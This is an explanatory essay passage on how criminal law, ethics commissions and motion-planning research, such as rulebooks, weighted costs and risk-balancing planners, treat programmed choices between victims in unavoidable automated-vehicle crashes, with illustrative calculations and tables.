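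Most swerves by human drivers take a fraction of a second, so a court can treat them as reflexes without deciding whether the driver chose well. A rule programmed in advance is not a reflex, so the engineer needs either a justification, which makes the rule lawful, or an argument that the death is not legally attributable to the engineer. *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity* (Santoni de Sio, 2017) uses the case of the English surgeons who separated conjoined twins to argue that a decision made calmly can still be justified.

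The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) raised an objection that would apply even to a rule everyone thought right. Suppose a car on a hillside road detects several children playing ahead. A human driver could choose to go over the cliff or to risk hitting them. In an automated car, someone else has already made that choice for the driver, in general terms and without seeing the situation. The Commission feared that the state would end up prescribing the "correct" moral decision and that people would lose control over their own deaths. This objection is serious for the person in the car, but weaker for the walker on the country road, whose survival always depended on someone else's decision.

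### A rule that lowers everyone's risk

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2016), in *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme*, examined a program that weighs potential victims against one another to keep the number and severity of injuries low. The argument for such a program is that, at the time of programming, nobody knows whether they will be the walker on the footpath or one of the two people in the lane, but each person is more likely to be in the larger group. A rule that favours larger groups therefore lowers each person's risk, and everyone has a reason to agree to it.

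In *Das Dilemma-Problem*, the criminal lawyer Schuster (2016) pointed out that the programmer is not dealing with a concrete emergency or particular people, and asked whether this prevents the law from attributing a death to the programmer at all. Those who think it does argue that someone who reduces a risk people already accept has not created a danger the law disapproves of.

In the country road case, braking gives each of the two people in the lane a 0.32 chance of dying, and swerving gives the walker a 0.45 chance. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the three has a risk of about 0.21 (2/3 × 0.32) if cars brake and 0.15 (1/3 × 0.45) if they swerve. Before the event, even the person who will turn out to be the walker should therefore prefer that cars swerve.

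But people are not equally likely to be in each position. Let *a* be the chance that a particular person is in the lane when such an emergency occurs, and *b* the chance that they are on the footpath. The swerve is better for that person only if

$$0.45\,b < 0.32\,a,\quad\text{that is,}\quad \frac{b}{a} < 0.71$$

With three interchangeable people, b/a is 0.5, so the condition holds. For someone who is three times as likely to be on the footpath as in the road, cars that swerve are about four times as dangerous as cars that brake.

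The difference between people inside and outside cars matters even more. Suppose a town has 50,000 people who mostly travel by car and 50,000 who mostly walk. The invented figures below show road deaths over ten years.

| Who or what drives | Deaths among car users | Deaths among walkers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Automated cars that always brake in lane | 20 | 10 | 30 |
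| Automated cars that minimise expected deaths | 8 | 16 | 24 |

Cars that minimise expected deaths would be safer for walkers than human drivers, but mostly because software doesn't drink, text or speed. The emergency decision rule accounts only for the drop from 30 deaths to 24, which combines twelve fewer deaths among car users with six more among walkers. A manufacturer's comparison with human drivers therefore gives walkers a reason to accept these cars only if human driving is the sole alternative, and not if they can have cars that brake in lane.

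One fix would be to count lives only among people in the same role, such as when a car must hit either one pedestrian in the roadway or two. Most pedestrians sometimes walk alone and sometimes with others, so their interests are much more alike. But a rule that favours groups is still worse for a night-shift worker who always walks home alone than for a child who walks to school with a class.

The argument also assumes that every car follows the same rule. If owners could opt out, those who did would still be protected by other people's cars without protecting others in return, which is one reason to make the settings compulsory. In *Self-Driving Vehicles, Autonomy and Justice*, Bracanović criticises compulsory settings, along with the belief that the settings should distribute deaths impartially between passengers and pedestrians and save as many people as possible.

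A more basic problem is that the reasoning seems to permit too much. In 1975 the philosopher John Harris imagined a lottery that picks healthy people at random and gives their organs to patients who would otherwise die. If each donor saves two or more patients, everyone's chance of dying young goes down, yet hardly anyone would call the lottery lawful. Defenders of the swerve can reply that the surgeons use the donor's body to save the patients, while the walker's death does not help save anyone. But this reply relies on the doctrine of double effect, so the reduction in everyone's risk is not enough on its own to justify the swerve.

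### How the Ethics Commission divided

The Ethics Commission accepted the argument, rejected its main consequence and then reopened the question. It first accepted that programming vehicles to minimise the number of victims could be compatible with human dignity if it reduced the risk to every road user "in equal measure". Before anyone could identify the victims, such a program would have been in their interest too. The Commission compared it to compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk of infection but harms a few people who cannot be identified in advance.

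The comparison is helpful up to a point. A vaccine protects the same person it might harm, as does a seat belt, which occasionally traps someone in a burning car. The swerve does nothing for the walker it endangers at that moment, so walkers benefit from the rule only if it saves them often enough in other emergencies.

The Commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It regarded every killing by an automated vehicle as wrong, and held that nobody is obliged to sacrifice their own life for strangers. But it suggested that the answer might be different if several people were already in imminent danger, since it then seemed reasonable to require the course that would kill the fewest people. The members could not agree on this point and recommended further study.

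These statements are consistent if the Commission meant that cars may be programmed to save the most lives among people who share a danger, but must not sacrifice the walker. That reading fits its rule against sacrificing uninvolved people. But it doesn't fit the argument about equal risk, because when a car is programmed, nobody is in danger yet and nobody is uninvolved.

A member of the Commission gave a more confident account in *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview published by the Technical University of Munich. The member said that the Commission had concluded, after much debate, that one can justify reducing the number of casualties. Asked how this fitted with the Constitutional Court's ruling against shooting down hijacked aircraft, the member answered that an aircraft contains real people whom we can identify, while no one knows beforehand who a general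 program's victims will be.

But the Aviation Security Act was also a general rule, which parliament passed before anyone knew whose flight it would affect. The one remaining difference is that a minister would have had to give an order about a particular aircraft, while no human gives an order about a particular walker. Yet the car's cameras have detected the walker by the time it swerves, and it would be strange for the walker to have less protection because software had replaced the minister.

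### Coca-Vila's alternative

The Spanish criminal lawyer Ivó Coca-Vila wants a car's program to be justifiable to the person it kills. He thinks the law defines what each individual is entitled to, and a car must respect those entitlements however many people would benefit from ignoring them. He therefore rejects treating society as one large person whose total losses the law should keep low.

Coca-Vila asks whose misfortune the danger is. As a rule, people must bear the misfortunes that strike them, even undeserved ones. They may pass a misfortune to an uninvolved person only to protect an interest that substantially outweighs that person's, as when a freezing hiker breaks into someone's hut. He refuses to add the interests of separate people together, so even ten lives never substantially outweigh one.

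People who caused the danger have less protection. The person they endanger may redirect the harm onto them, unless doing so would protect something far less important than what they could lose. Coca-Vila applies these principles to five cases.

| Situation | What the car must do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes fail, and the car can save its passenger only by mounting the pavement and killing a pedestrian | Stay off the pavement | The pedestrian has nothing to do with the danger |
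| Ten young adults run recklessly into the road, and avoiding them would kill an elderly cyclist | Hit the young adults | They carelessly caused the danger, and their number does not count |
| The car can save its passenger only by entering an emergency escape lane, where two children are playing in the sand | Enter the escape lane | The lane exists so that cars in trouble can go there |
| Braking for a careless pedestrian would kill a motorcyclist who is following too closely | Choose at random | Both are equally responsible, and neither has the better claim |
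| A motorcyclist without a helmet would die, while one with a helmet in the next lane would have only minor injuries | Hit the rider with the helmet | A life vastly outweighs a minor injury |

The escape lane result is the hardest to accept, because the children did nothing wrong and the car was not heading for them until it turned. Coca-Vila replies that a car's physical direction does not determine whose misfortune it is. The road's designers had already decided where cars in trouble would go, so the car follows an existing plan rather than moving the danger onto somebody new. The same reasoning protects the walker on the country road, because nobody plans for cars to use a footpath.

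In the helmet case, a planner that minimises harm would always hit the rider with better protection, and so would put riders at greater risk for wearing a helmet. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin list false incentives of this kind among the problems. Coca-Vila limits the effect by giving the rider who carelessly wears no helmet a reduced claim to help. The car may cause the helmeted rider minor injuries to save the other rider's life, but if it would break one of the helmeted rider's bones, it must stay in its lane and the rider without a helmet dies. Many people would find that too strict, since a broken bone heals.

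Coca-Vila's random choice would also ignore how many people were on each side. If two pedestrians and one motorcyclist shared a danger equally, he would give each side the same odds of being spared. This method treats the motorcyclist as an equal and prevents an engineer's prejudices from influencing the choice, but it would result in 1.5 expected deaths, compared with 1 for a car that always spared the pair.

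The theory's treatment of fault is hard to apply. A court can spend months finding out why ten people ran into the road, such as whether they were drunk or running from an attacker, but a car has only moments. Some German lawyers who also want fault to count would exempt children, which requires the car to recognise them. A manufacturer that can't establish fault reliably would do better to rely on the theory's rule that cars do not leave the roadway to hit people who are away from traffic, because applying that rule requires only a map.

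### Imposing a risk or killing?

Some defenders of a life-saving program argue that the question of justification doesn't arise, because the engineer doesn't kill anyone and only imposes a small risk, as every car maker does. German lawyers call this permitted risk. The law permits driving even though traffic will kill some people each year, so selling a roadworthy car doesn't count as homicide.

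For any individual walker, the risk from the rule may indeed be tiny. It looks different across a fleet. If the country road emergency happens ten times, the chance that at least one walker dies is

$$1-0.55^{10}\approx 0.997$$

The engineer can be practically certain that somebody will die without knowing who. In criminal law, a killing can be intentional even if the killer doesn't know who the victim will be, as when someone throws a grenade into a crowd of strangers. But ordinary car makers also know that their cars will almost certainly kill someone. If near-certainty across a fleet were enough to establish intent, every car maker would count as intending to kill.

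How the death comes about matters more. In most crashes a car fails to avoid somebody, but in the swerve the software detects a person on a safe footpath, compares that route with another and chooses the footpath. Wörner accepts that permitted risk covers some of what programmers do, but not the choice between one victim and another.

Her view is persuasive when death is likely and much less so when it isn't. Nobody would call it killing if a car moved over a little to give a cyclist more room, even though this slightly increases the danger to someone else. A 45% chance of death is far higher than the ordinary risk of walking on a footpath. But section 34 sets no numerical limit, and nobody has fixed the probability of death at which imposing a risk becomes killing.

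### Does staying on course count as an omission?

German lawyers give the duty not to kill priority over the duty to rescue. A manufacturer might try to comply by programming a car to change nothing in an emergency, so that any deaths result from an omission, but such a car could not brake, because braking is also an intervention. In the early 1970s the German jurist Harro Otto described a human driver who must either brake and kill a motorcyclist or keep going and hit a pedestrian. Braking is a positive act that kills the motorcyclist, while not braking is only a failure to save the pedestrian. If the duty not to kill always took priority, the driver would have to run the pedestrian over at full speed.

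Almost nobody accepts that result. Some scholars avoid it by redescribing the case, for instance as a conflict between a duty to brake and a duty to maintain speed. Coca-Vila thinks this evades the problem, because any command can be rewritten as a prohibition, and a mother who starves her child is as guilty as one who strangles it. He concludes that the difference between acting and omitting cannot determine which of the two duties takes priority.

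The distinction between acting and doing nothing is even weaker for programmers, because a planner cannot do nothing. Some German criminal lawyers therefore argue that the programmer faces two prohibitions, one against killing the pair and one against killing the walker, and may choose which to obey. They compare the programmer to someone in a panicking crowd who cannot avoid stepping on one of two fallen people.

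One objection comes from an old maxim of the philosopher Christian Wolff, that prohibitions never conflict because a person can obey all of them by doing nothing. Wörner agrees and argues that the programmer is in the same position as Welzel's railway official. The person in the crowd has to step somewhere, but nobody has to write software for cars. Opponents reply that refusing to build the cars would save no one if human drivers then killed more people.

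Even if the programmer were free to choose, that freedom would not require the car to save as many lives as possible. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients may choose either patient. A programmer with the same freedom could send the car at the walker to save one person in the lane, or even send it at two people to spare one. A rule that the car should hit fewer people therefore needs a separate reason why the number of people matters.

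Braking in lane is therefore lawful because it is what traffic law calls for and other road users expect when a car is in trouble, and because it does not endanger the walker, who was already safe. The manufacturer had hoped it would be lawful because the software was not acting, but the software does act when it brakes.

### Who could be prosecuted?

If a programmed swerve kills a pedestrian, a German prosecutor cannot charge the automated system. Criminal responsibility requires human misconduct, according to Universität Würzburg's *Infobrief Strafrechtliche Produkthaftung*, a newsletter on criminal product liability. German law can fine companies but doesn't convict them of crimes. The person in the car is usually just a passenger, and the owner isn't criminally liable merely for owning it. Schuster sees the serious risk with manufacturers and developers, which in practice means the engineer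 who wrote the rule and the managers who approved it.

The charge depends on what these people knew and accepted. German law treats a killing as intentional if the person wanted the death, knew it was practically certain, or thought it possible and accepted it (conditional intention). Someone who saw the danger but seriously trusted that nothing would happen is only negligent. The engineer can hope that the emergency never arises, but wrote the rule for the case in which it does, and would find it hard to deny having accepted the walker's death. The likely charge is therefore intentional homicide.

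An engineer who programs the car to brake in lane has also foreseen and accepted that the two people there may die. Both engineers have the same state of mind and differ only in whether the rule they wrote was lawful, so a prosecutor who focuses on intention still has to answer the question about weighing lives.

Negligence is the more realistic charge for most deaths, for example if the company tested its sensors badly or let the car take blind bends too fast. The Ethics Commission compared automated systems with airbags. If an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, the death is a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonable to minimise such risks. The comparison suits a car that failed to recognise the walker, but not one that recognised the walker and steered at them as designed.

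Knowledge gained after the sale can make the charge more serious. In 1990 Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld convictions of managers whose company had kept selling a leather spray after customers reported breathing problems. The courts treated injuries from the later sales as intentional. The same reasoning could apply to a car maker that learns from its first fatal swerve how the rule behaves and leaves the software unchanged.

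Engineers might even be criminally liable before anyone dies. Mitsch (2018), in *Probleme der Kollisionsfälle beim autonomen Fahren*, asks whether a programmer who knows that the software may one day kill someone without justification is already attempting manslaughter while writing it. If not, the attempt begins later, perhaps when the car starts moving towards the victim. A 1997 decision by the Federal Court of Justice suggests the later moment. A man had left poisoned schnapps in his house for burglars who might return, but they never did. The court held that if a victim's arrival is uncertain, the attempt begins only when the victim comes within reach of the trap. By that reasoning, an engineer whose cars never meet the emergency has not attempted manslaughter.

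In England, a company itself can commit corporate manslaughter if its senior managers organised its activities in a grossly negligent way and somebody died as a result. Under the American Model Penal Code, manslaughter usually requires recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Because the risk must be unjustifiable, the engineer can argue in defence that the rule reduces deaths overall, a balancing of lives that a German court would exclude.

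Official approval may offer some protection in Germany. Section 17 of the Criminal Code excuses people who broke the law because of an unavoidable mistake about what it allowed. Unlike necessity, this excuse doesn't require the person to have acted under pressure, so an engineer who programmed the choice in advance could use it. A company that showed the authority its rule and received approval would have a reasonable claim to the excuse. The claim would be much weaker if the company hadn't told the authority how its cars count people and had relied on section 1e of the Road Traffic Act not mentioning numbers.

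## Can these legal differences be turned into code?

Engineers can write most legal positions on sacrificing lives as short instructions to a planner. In code, German law and the Model Penal Code may differ by little more than the order of three scores. It is harder to supply the numbers the law leaves out, such as how likely it must be that someone is on the pavement before a rule protecting that person applies.

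Suppose three pedestrians are in the path of an automated car carrying one passenger. Nobody has broken a traffic rule. The car can brake in a straight line, swerve onto the pavement where somebody is walking, or steer into a wall and endanger only the passenger.

| Trajectory | Who is in danger | Chance of death for each | Expected deaths | Highest individual risk | Risk moved onto an uninvolved person |
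|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake straight | Three pedestrians | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Swerve onto the pavement | One walker | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Hit the wall | The passenger | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

In the last column, the passenger counts as involved because they were travelling in the car that created the danger. The German Ethics Commission took roughly that view, though someone who merely sat in a driverless taxi might object.

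### Three ways to write a legal rule

The simplest method is to have the planner discard every forbidden trajectory and choose the best of the rest. A ban on steering at uninvolved people rules out the swerve, whether three people or thirty are in the road. The method fails when every trajectory is forbidden. If a legislature banned any trajectory that endangers a life, the planner would discard all three trajectories and have none left to carry out while the car was still moving.

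A strict order of priorities avoids this problem because it ranks trajectories without removing any. Mathematicians call such an order lexicographic because dictionaries sort words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. Suppose the first priority is to move no risk onto uninvolved people and the second is to minimise expected deaths. Braking and hitting the wall tie on the first priority, but hitting the wall is better on the second, with 0.8 expected deaths against 1.2 for braking. The car therefore hits the wall and endangers its own passenger, a result that a lawyer who only wanted to protect the walker may not expect.

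Exact ties are rare in real traffic. If braking also created a 0.001 risk for an uninvolved cyclist at the roadside and hitting the wall did not, that risk would settle the choice before the planner compared expected deaths. Engineers can set the planner to ignore differences below a certain limit, but someone has to choose that limit.

A weighted cost adds the scores together:

$$J = D + \lambda U$$

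D is the number of expected deaths, U is the risk moved onto uninvolved people, and λ is the extra weight given to that risk. If λ is 1 and there is no wall, swerving scores 1.4 and braking scores 1.2, so the car chooses the lower score and brakes. With a fourth pedestrian in the road, braking scores 1.6 and the car swerves. A larger λ only raises the number of pedestrians needed to change the result. A weighted score therefore cannot express the German ban on weighing lives, which holds for any number of people. It suits New York's statute better, because the statute requires the harm avoided to "clearly" outweigh the harm caused, and lawyers could argue about how large a λ that word implies.

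A weighted sum can imitate a strict order of priority if each rule is either kept or broken. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for testing automated driving, gives each rule a weight of 2 to the power of the number of rules below it. Four rules ranked in a single line get weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule adds 8 to the sum, while breaking the other three together adds only 7. This no longer works when violations vary in size, because a large violation of a minor rule can then add more to the sum than a small violation of a major one.

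### Rulebooks and their local versions

The best-known use of strict priorities is the rulebook, which engineers at the self-driving company nuTonomy developed for their own cars. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) define a rule as a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score, where zero means that the car complied. For a speed limit, they prefer to score the time spent above the limit, because if the score could only be 0 or 1, a car that had to speed briefly would score the same whether or not it slowed down again. For an unavoidable collision with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy that the car transfers to human bodies.

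That last score rises with the number of people hit, even though the number isn't an explicit input, because hitting two people transfers more energy than hitting one in the same way. The benchmark by Chang and colleagues has a similar effect. Its first rule prohibits collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users, and the violation score adds up the energy of the collisions with each of them. A lawyer could approve the rule "avoid collisions with pedestrians" without noticing that the formula for scoring violations adds up collision energy across victims.

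The choice of formula can change the car's path even when the rule stays the same. To score how well a car keeps its distance from other vehicles, Chang and colleagues use the largest single violation during the trip, but they also tested the sum of all violations. Scoring by the largest violation favours a trajectory with many small intrusions over one with a single large intrusion, while scoring by the sum can favour the opposite. For risk to people, the equivalent choice is between the highest individual risk and the expected number of deaths, which a German and an American lawyer might argue over.

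A rulebook can leave some pairs of rules unranked. Censi and colleagues propose a base rulebook containing what many countries share, which engineers then adapt to local law in three ways. They can rank two rules the base left unranked, merge rules of equal rank into one score, or add a new rule below all the others. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these changes reverses a preference the earlier rulebook had settled.

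The laws on necessity could fit this scheme. Suppose the base contains three unranked rules: move no danger onto uninvolved people, keep the highest individual risk low, and keep expected deaths low. Each of the three trajectories does better than each of the others on at least one rule, so the base leaves the choice open. A German version could rank the rules in the order listed, and the car would brake. A version for an American state that follows the Model Penal Code's commentary could put expected deaths first, and the car would swerve.

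The scheme works only if the base rulebook already includes the rule about uninvolved people. If it doesn't, German engineers can add that rule only at the bottom, where it would only break ties. The drafters of an international rulebook would therefore have to include the rule from the start, even for countries that give it little weight.

Censi and colleagues tested an unavoidable collision on their research car, a Renault Zoe set up for driving on the left. The planner received false information that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and were approaching at 1 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s (34 km/h) and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed nearly 13 metres to stop. At that rate of braking, it would still have been travelling at about 4 m/s when it reached the vehicle in its own lane.

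When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave the car more distance to slow down. The engineers then split the rule in two and ranked collisions that would be the car's fault as worse than collisions that someone else had caused. Under the new ranking, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving against traffic, which made the impact harder but avoided a collision that would have been the car's fault.

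The experiment shows that changing one priority can change who gets hit. It is less useful as a model of any country's law, because the score used only the car's own speed on impact, not the number of people in each vehicle. The second version resembles the Chinese argument that people who create a danger should bear it. It would also appeal to a manufacturer that mainly wants to avoid paying damages, and the code would be the same in either case.

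The company's production system had about 15 rules at the time. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups, including a rule against scaring farm animals. They put human safety at the top and considered the other priorities open to discussion. They also thought that national or global regulations should set the priorities for safety and liability after a public debate, so that engineers don't have to.

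Researchers have since translated more traffic law into a form planners can use. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, describes German motorway rules and provisions of the Vienna Convention written in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must hold at every moment or at some later moment. For example, a rule might state that "at no time during the trip may the car's outline overlap a pedestrian's." *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) combines such formulas with strict priorities. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) addresses how to follow a rulebook fast enough for driving. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) covers the harder case of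 several vehicles that plan around one another.

Ranking rules by legal force gives a different order from ranking them by importance. *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (2025) sorts British and American rules into four levels by how binding they are. Under this system, a mandatory rule about energy-absorbing bonnets would presumably outrank advice to keep a safe distance, although following the advice may save more lives.

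### A planner that balances several principles

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) combines all three methods in open-source software, and its journal version of February 2023 drew wide attention. For each trajectory, the planner calculates the risk to every road user by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm depends on speed, mass, angle and point of impact, and on whether the person is inside a vehicle. The researchers deliberately left out age and sex.

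The planner then sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity and chooses from the highest level that has any. A trajectory that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk drops to a lower level. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the limit, for example, the car waits behind. The limit works as a forbidden set with a fallback, so the planner still has a trajectory to carry out when none is within the limit. In a dilemma, every trajectory would probably exceed the limit, so it would not help the planner choose among them.

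Within a level, the planner uses a weighted cost. In normal driving this includes comfort and progress, but once no valid trajectory remains, only risk counts:

$$J_{risk}=w_B J_B+w_E J_E+w_M J_M-w_B J_R$$

J_B is the average risk to everyone in the scene. J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of people, so it penalises a trajectory that puts one person in much more danger than the rest. J_M is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. J_R reduces the weight of people who are responsible for the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. The *w* terms are the weights.

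The wall example shows how much depends on those weights. Suppose a collision is certain on each path, harm is measured by the chance of death, and responsibility is left out. With five people in the scene, the costs are as follows.

| Term | Brake | Swerve | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average difference in risk | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Greatest harm | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
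| Total with equal weights | 0.88 | 1.12 | 1.28 |

With equal weights, the car brakes. If the weight on average risk is more than about 3.4 times each of the other two weights, the car swerves. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights as an illustration and left the final values to a future social consensus. They expected that different countries, cultures or even individuals might want different weights.

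The formula has no term for uninvolved people. If nobody broke a rule, it treats the walker and the three pedestrians in the road alike. The braking result may therefore resemble German law, but for a different reason, and a larger crowd in the road could change it. With ten pedestrians in the road and the same weights, the average risk from braking rises to 0.33 and the average risk from swerving falls to 0.06. The formula still favors braking because the term for greatest harm doesn't depend on the number of people, but a manufacturer could reverse the result by changing one setting.

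The responsibility term is closer to the Chinese debate and to Coca-Vila's theory. If the three pedestrians had run out against a red light, the planner would give their risk less weight. The designers keep this discount below 100%, so the planner would never ignore the risk completely. They also assign drivers of cars and lorries a small share of responsibility however well they drive, because heavy vehicles make traffic more dangerous. They admit that software can't tell a careless pedestrian from one fleeing for their life.

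Geisslinger and colleagues tested three planners in 2,000 simulated scenarios: their own ethical planner, a selfish one that minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner put pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside the car in much less danger than the selfish one did, while the car's own risk stayed similar. The evidence from simulated crashes was weaker, because there were few of them and the total harm to other road users was about the same with the ethical and selfish planners.

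The simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the designers could not test the responsibility term. TUM (2023) announced road tests with a research vehicle called EDGAR, but the results above come from simulation alone.

*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) is a reply to the planner's designers. According to the summary of the debate in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), critics objected that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can contradict each other. They do contradict each other in the example, where average risk favours swerving and the other two terms favour braking. A defender could answer that the weights exist to settle such conflicts, but that leaves the legal question to whoever sets them.

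Tolksdorf and colleagues add that the planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. A car that cuts in front of another may be safe by its own calculation but still surprise the other driver, who had it in a blind spot. A crash can also hurt a cyclist far more than the people in the car. Their own planner can be set to minimise the car's risk, everyone else's risk, or the average of the two.

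In 683 simulated scenarios, mostly at junctions, the averaging setting raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%, compared with the setting that considered only the car. The size of these changes depended on how well others could predict the car. The setting that considered only other people did worst overall because it put the car in much more danger with little extra benefit to anyone else.

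These figures concern ordinary merging and turning, where the law tolerates small shifts of risk, but they are still relevant to the German and European rule that a car may not rank people outside it below its occupants. The setting that considers only the car breaks that rule. Because the rule does not forbid ranking the occupants lower, the setting that considers only other people complies. In the example, a car with that setting would steer into the wall every time.

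### Four rules for the same emergency

A manufacturer could give the car one of four simpler rules, each resembling a legal position. The rule about uninvolved people leaves both braking and the wall as options, so the table adds a second step, which is to choose the trajectory with the lower individual risk.

| Rule | The car's choice | Closest legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest expected deaths | Swerve | The Model Penal Code, as its commentary reads it |
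| Move no danger onto uninvolved people | Brake | German criminal law, and the common view in Jewish and Islamic law |
| Lowest maximum individual risk | Brake | None exactly; closest to the German comparison of people one by one |
| No evasive steering that causes another collision | Brake | UN Regulation 157 |

Minimising expected deaths would be a poor guide to American law as a whole, because state necessity statutes are often stricter than the Model Penal Code and product liability may favour braking. In New York, for example, a jury might not find 0.7 expected deaths clearly better than 1.2.

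The ban on shifting danger onto others fits the prevailing German view well, though some scholars would allow the swerve if the walker were standing in the roadway and so shared the danger. The second step is even less certain, because German law lets a driver brake here but doesn't require a car to compare its passenger's 0.8 with a pedestrian's 0.4.

The lowest-maximum rule matches German law only by coincidence. If swerving put the walker at a risk of 0.35 instead of 0.7, the car would swerve under this rule, because braking would put every pedestrian at a higher risk. A German lawyer would still object to a 35% chance of killing a bystander. The rule also doesn't account for how many people are at risk. The car would put thirty people at a risk of 0.40 each to avoid putting one person at 0.41, which no legal system in this comparison requires.

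Regulation 157 applies only to roads without pedestrians, so its rule can be applied to a street with pedestrians only by analogy. Engineers find this attractive because the car needs little information to follow the rule. To avoid a second collision, it only has to know whether the new path is clear, whereas minimising expected deaths would require counting the people on every path and estimating each one's chance of dying.

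Spain and Japan do not appear in the table because their codes accept harm equal to the harm averted. If a court there treats one death as no worse than another, it can accept both braking and swerving. An engineer could encode such a law as a small set of forbidden trajectories, but the manufacturer would still have to choose among the rest.

### What happens when the car is wrong?

The four rules give these results only if the car's estimates are right. In the next table, the two rules that protect a person on the new path apply once the car estimates at least a 5% chance that someone is there.

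| What the car believes | Fewest expected deaths | No danger moved onto uninvolved people | Lowest maximum individual risk | No second collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original figures | Swerve | Brake | Brake | Brake |
| Only one of the three shapes in the road is a person | Brake | Brake | Brake | Brake |
| The chance that someone is on the pavement is 50% | Swerve | Brake | Swerve | Brake |
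| The road is slippery, so braking gives each pedestrian a 0.85 chance of death | Swerve | Hit the wall | Swerve | Brake |
| Nobody is on the pavement | Swerve | Swerve | Swerve | Swerve |

If the last belief is false, the car steers toward the walker under every rule, including the German one. A ban on endangering uninvolved people protects only the people the sensors detect. A court would then have to judge a detection failure, not a rule for weighing one life against three.

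As on the country road, doubt about who is in the lane can reverse the fewest-deaths rule's choice. The car brakes once the probability that each shape is a person falls below about 0.58. If it detects only one of three people, it will brake and cause 1.2 expected deaths, when swerving would have caused 0.7. If there is only one person and it mistakes two shadows for others, it will swerve, endangering a bystander and causing 0.7 expected deaths, when braking would have caused 0.4. The second mistake adds fewer expected deaths but would be much harder to defend in court.

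An error about the road surface can be just as serious. If the car wrongly classifies the road as slippery, the rule about uninvolved people sends it into the wall, where the passenger has a 0.8 chance of dying. Braking on the dry road would have given no one a risk above 0.4.

The 5% limit has large effects too. Suppose the car calculates a 6% chance that someone is on the pavement. Swerving would cause 0.042 expected deaths (0.06 × 0.7), but the ban applies, so the car brakes, which causes 1.2 expected deaths. If the chance is 4%, the car swerves. Over a hundred emergencies at 4%, swerving would kill about three people on the pavement, while braking would kill about 120 pedestrians. Few people would insist on a limit of zero after seeing those figures. German law leaves some room for a limit above zero but does not set one.

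The planner also repeats its calculation many times a second. If its estimate moves back and forth across a limit, the car may start to swerve, return to its lane and start again, losing grip and distance each time. Engineers can make the car stick to a choice once it starts to act, but it may then continue towards a pedestrian it detects a moment later.

Hölzer reads both Regulation 157 and the German statute as allowing evasive action only when the car can sufficiently predict how much harm it will avoid. The table gives this view some support. The rule against a second collision leads to braking in every row except the last, so small errors in the car's estimates rarely change what it does. That stability is an engineering advantage, and a manufacturer can value it without taking a position on whether the number of lives should matter. But whenever the estimates are correct, the three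 pedestrians are worse off because of the rule.

### Is the law too vague to constrain code?

Sütfeld, Bronson and Kirchmair (2025), in *Automated Vehicle Regulation Needs to Speak to Code, not to Humans*, argue that European and German rules for automated vehicles are incomplete and exceptionally vague. They ask what the rules require in three traffic scenarios where ethical, legal and practical claims conflict. They think the drafters wrote for human readers, who can interpret abstract words, and overlooked that software perceives imprecisely and works with probabilities.

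Somebody therefore has to translate the words into numbers. Sütfeld and colleagues think the possible translations differ so much that the rules fail to guide or limit a car's behaviour "in any meaningful way". If regulators don't do the translation, manufacturers will, which means private companies will be making ethical decisions that affect public safety.

The example largely supports them. Section 1e of the German Road Traffic Act requires a car to reduce harm. One manufacturer could program its car to swerve and say that this reduces expected deaths. Another could program its car to brake and say that this keeps each person's risk as low as possible. A third could choose to hit the wall, which also causes fewer expected deaths than braking and spares everyone outside the car. None would break the ban on using personal characteristics, so all three could claim to comply, although each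 would endanger different people. The European rules leave manufacturers the same choice.

Even Regulation 157, the most specific of the rules, leaves a gap, because its ban on causing a second collision covers vehicles and road users but not walls. Its requirement that steering be at least as safe as braking is also ambiguous. Steering into the wall passes if an engineer adds everyone's risk together, because the total is 0.8, compared with 1.2 for braking. It fails if the engineer checks the occupants separately, because braking would have put the passenger in no danger.

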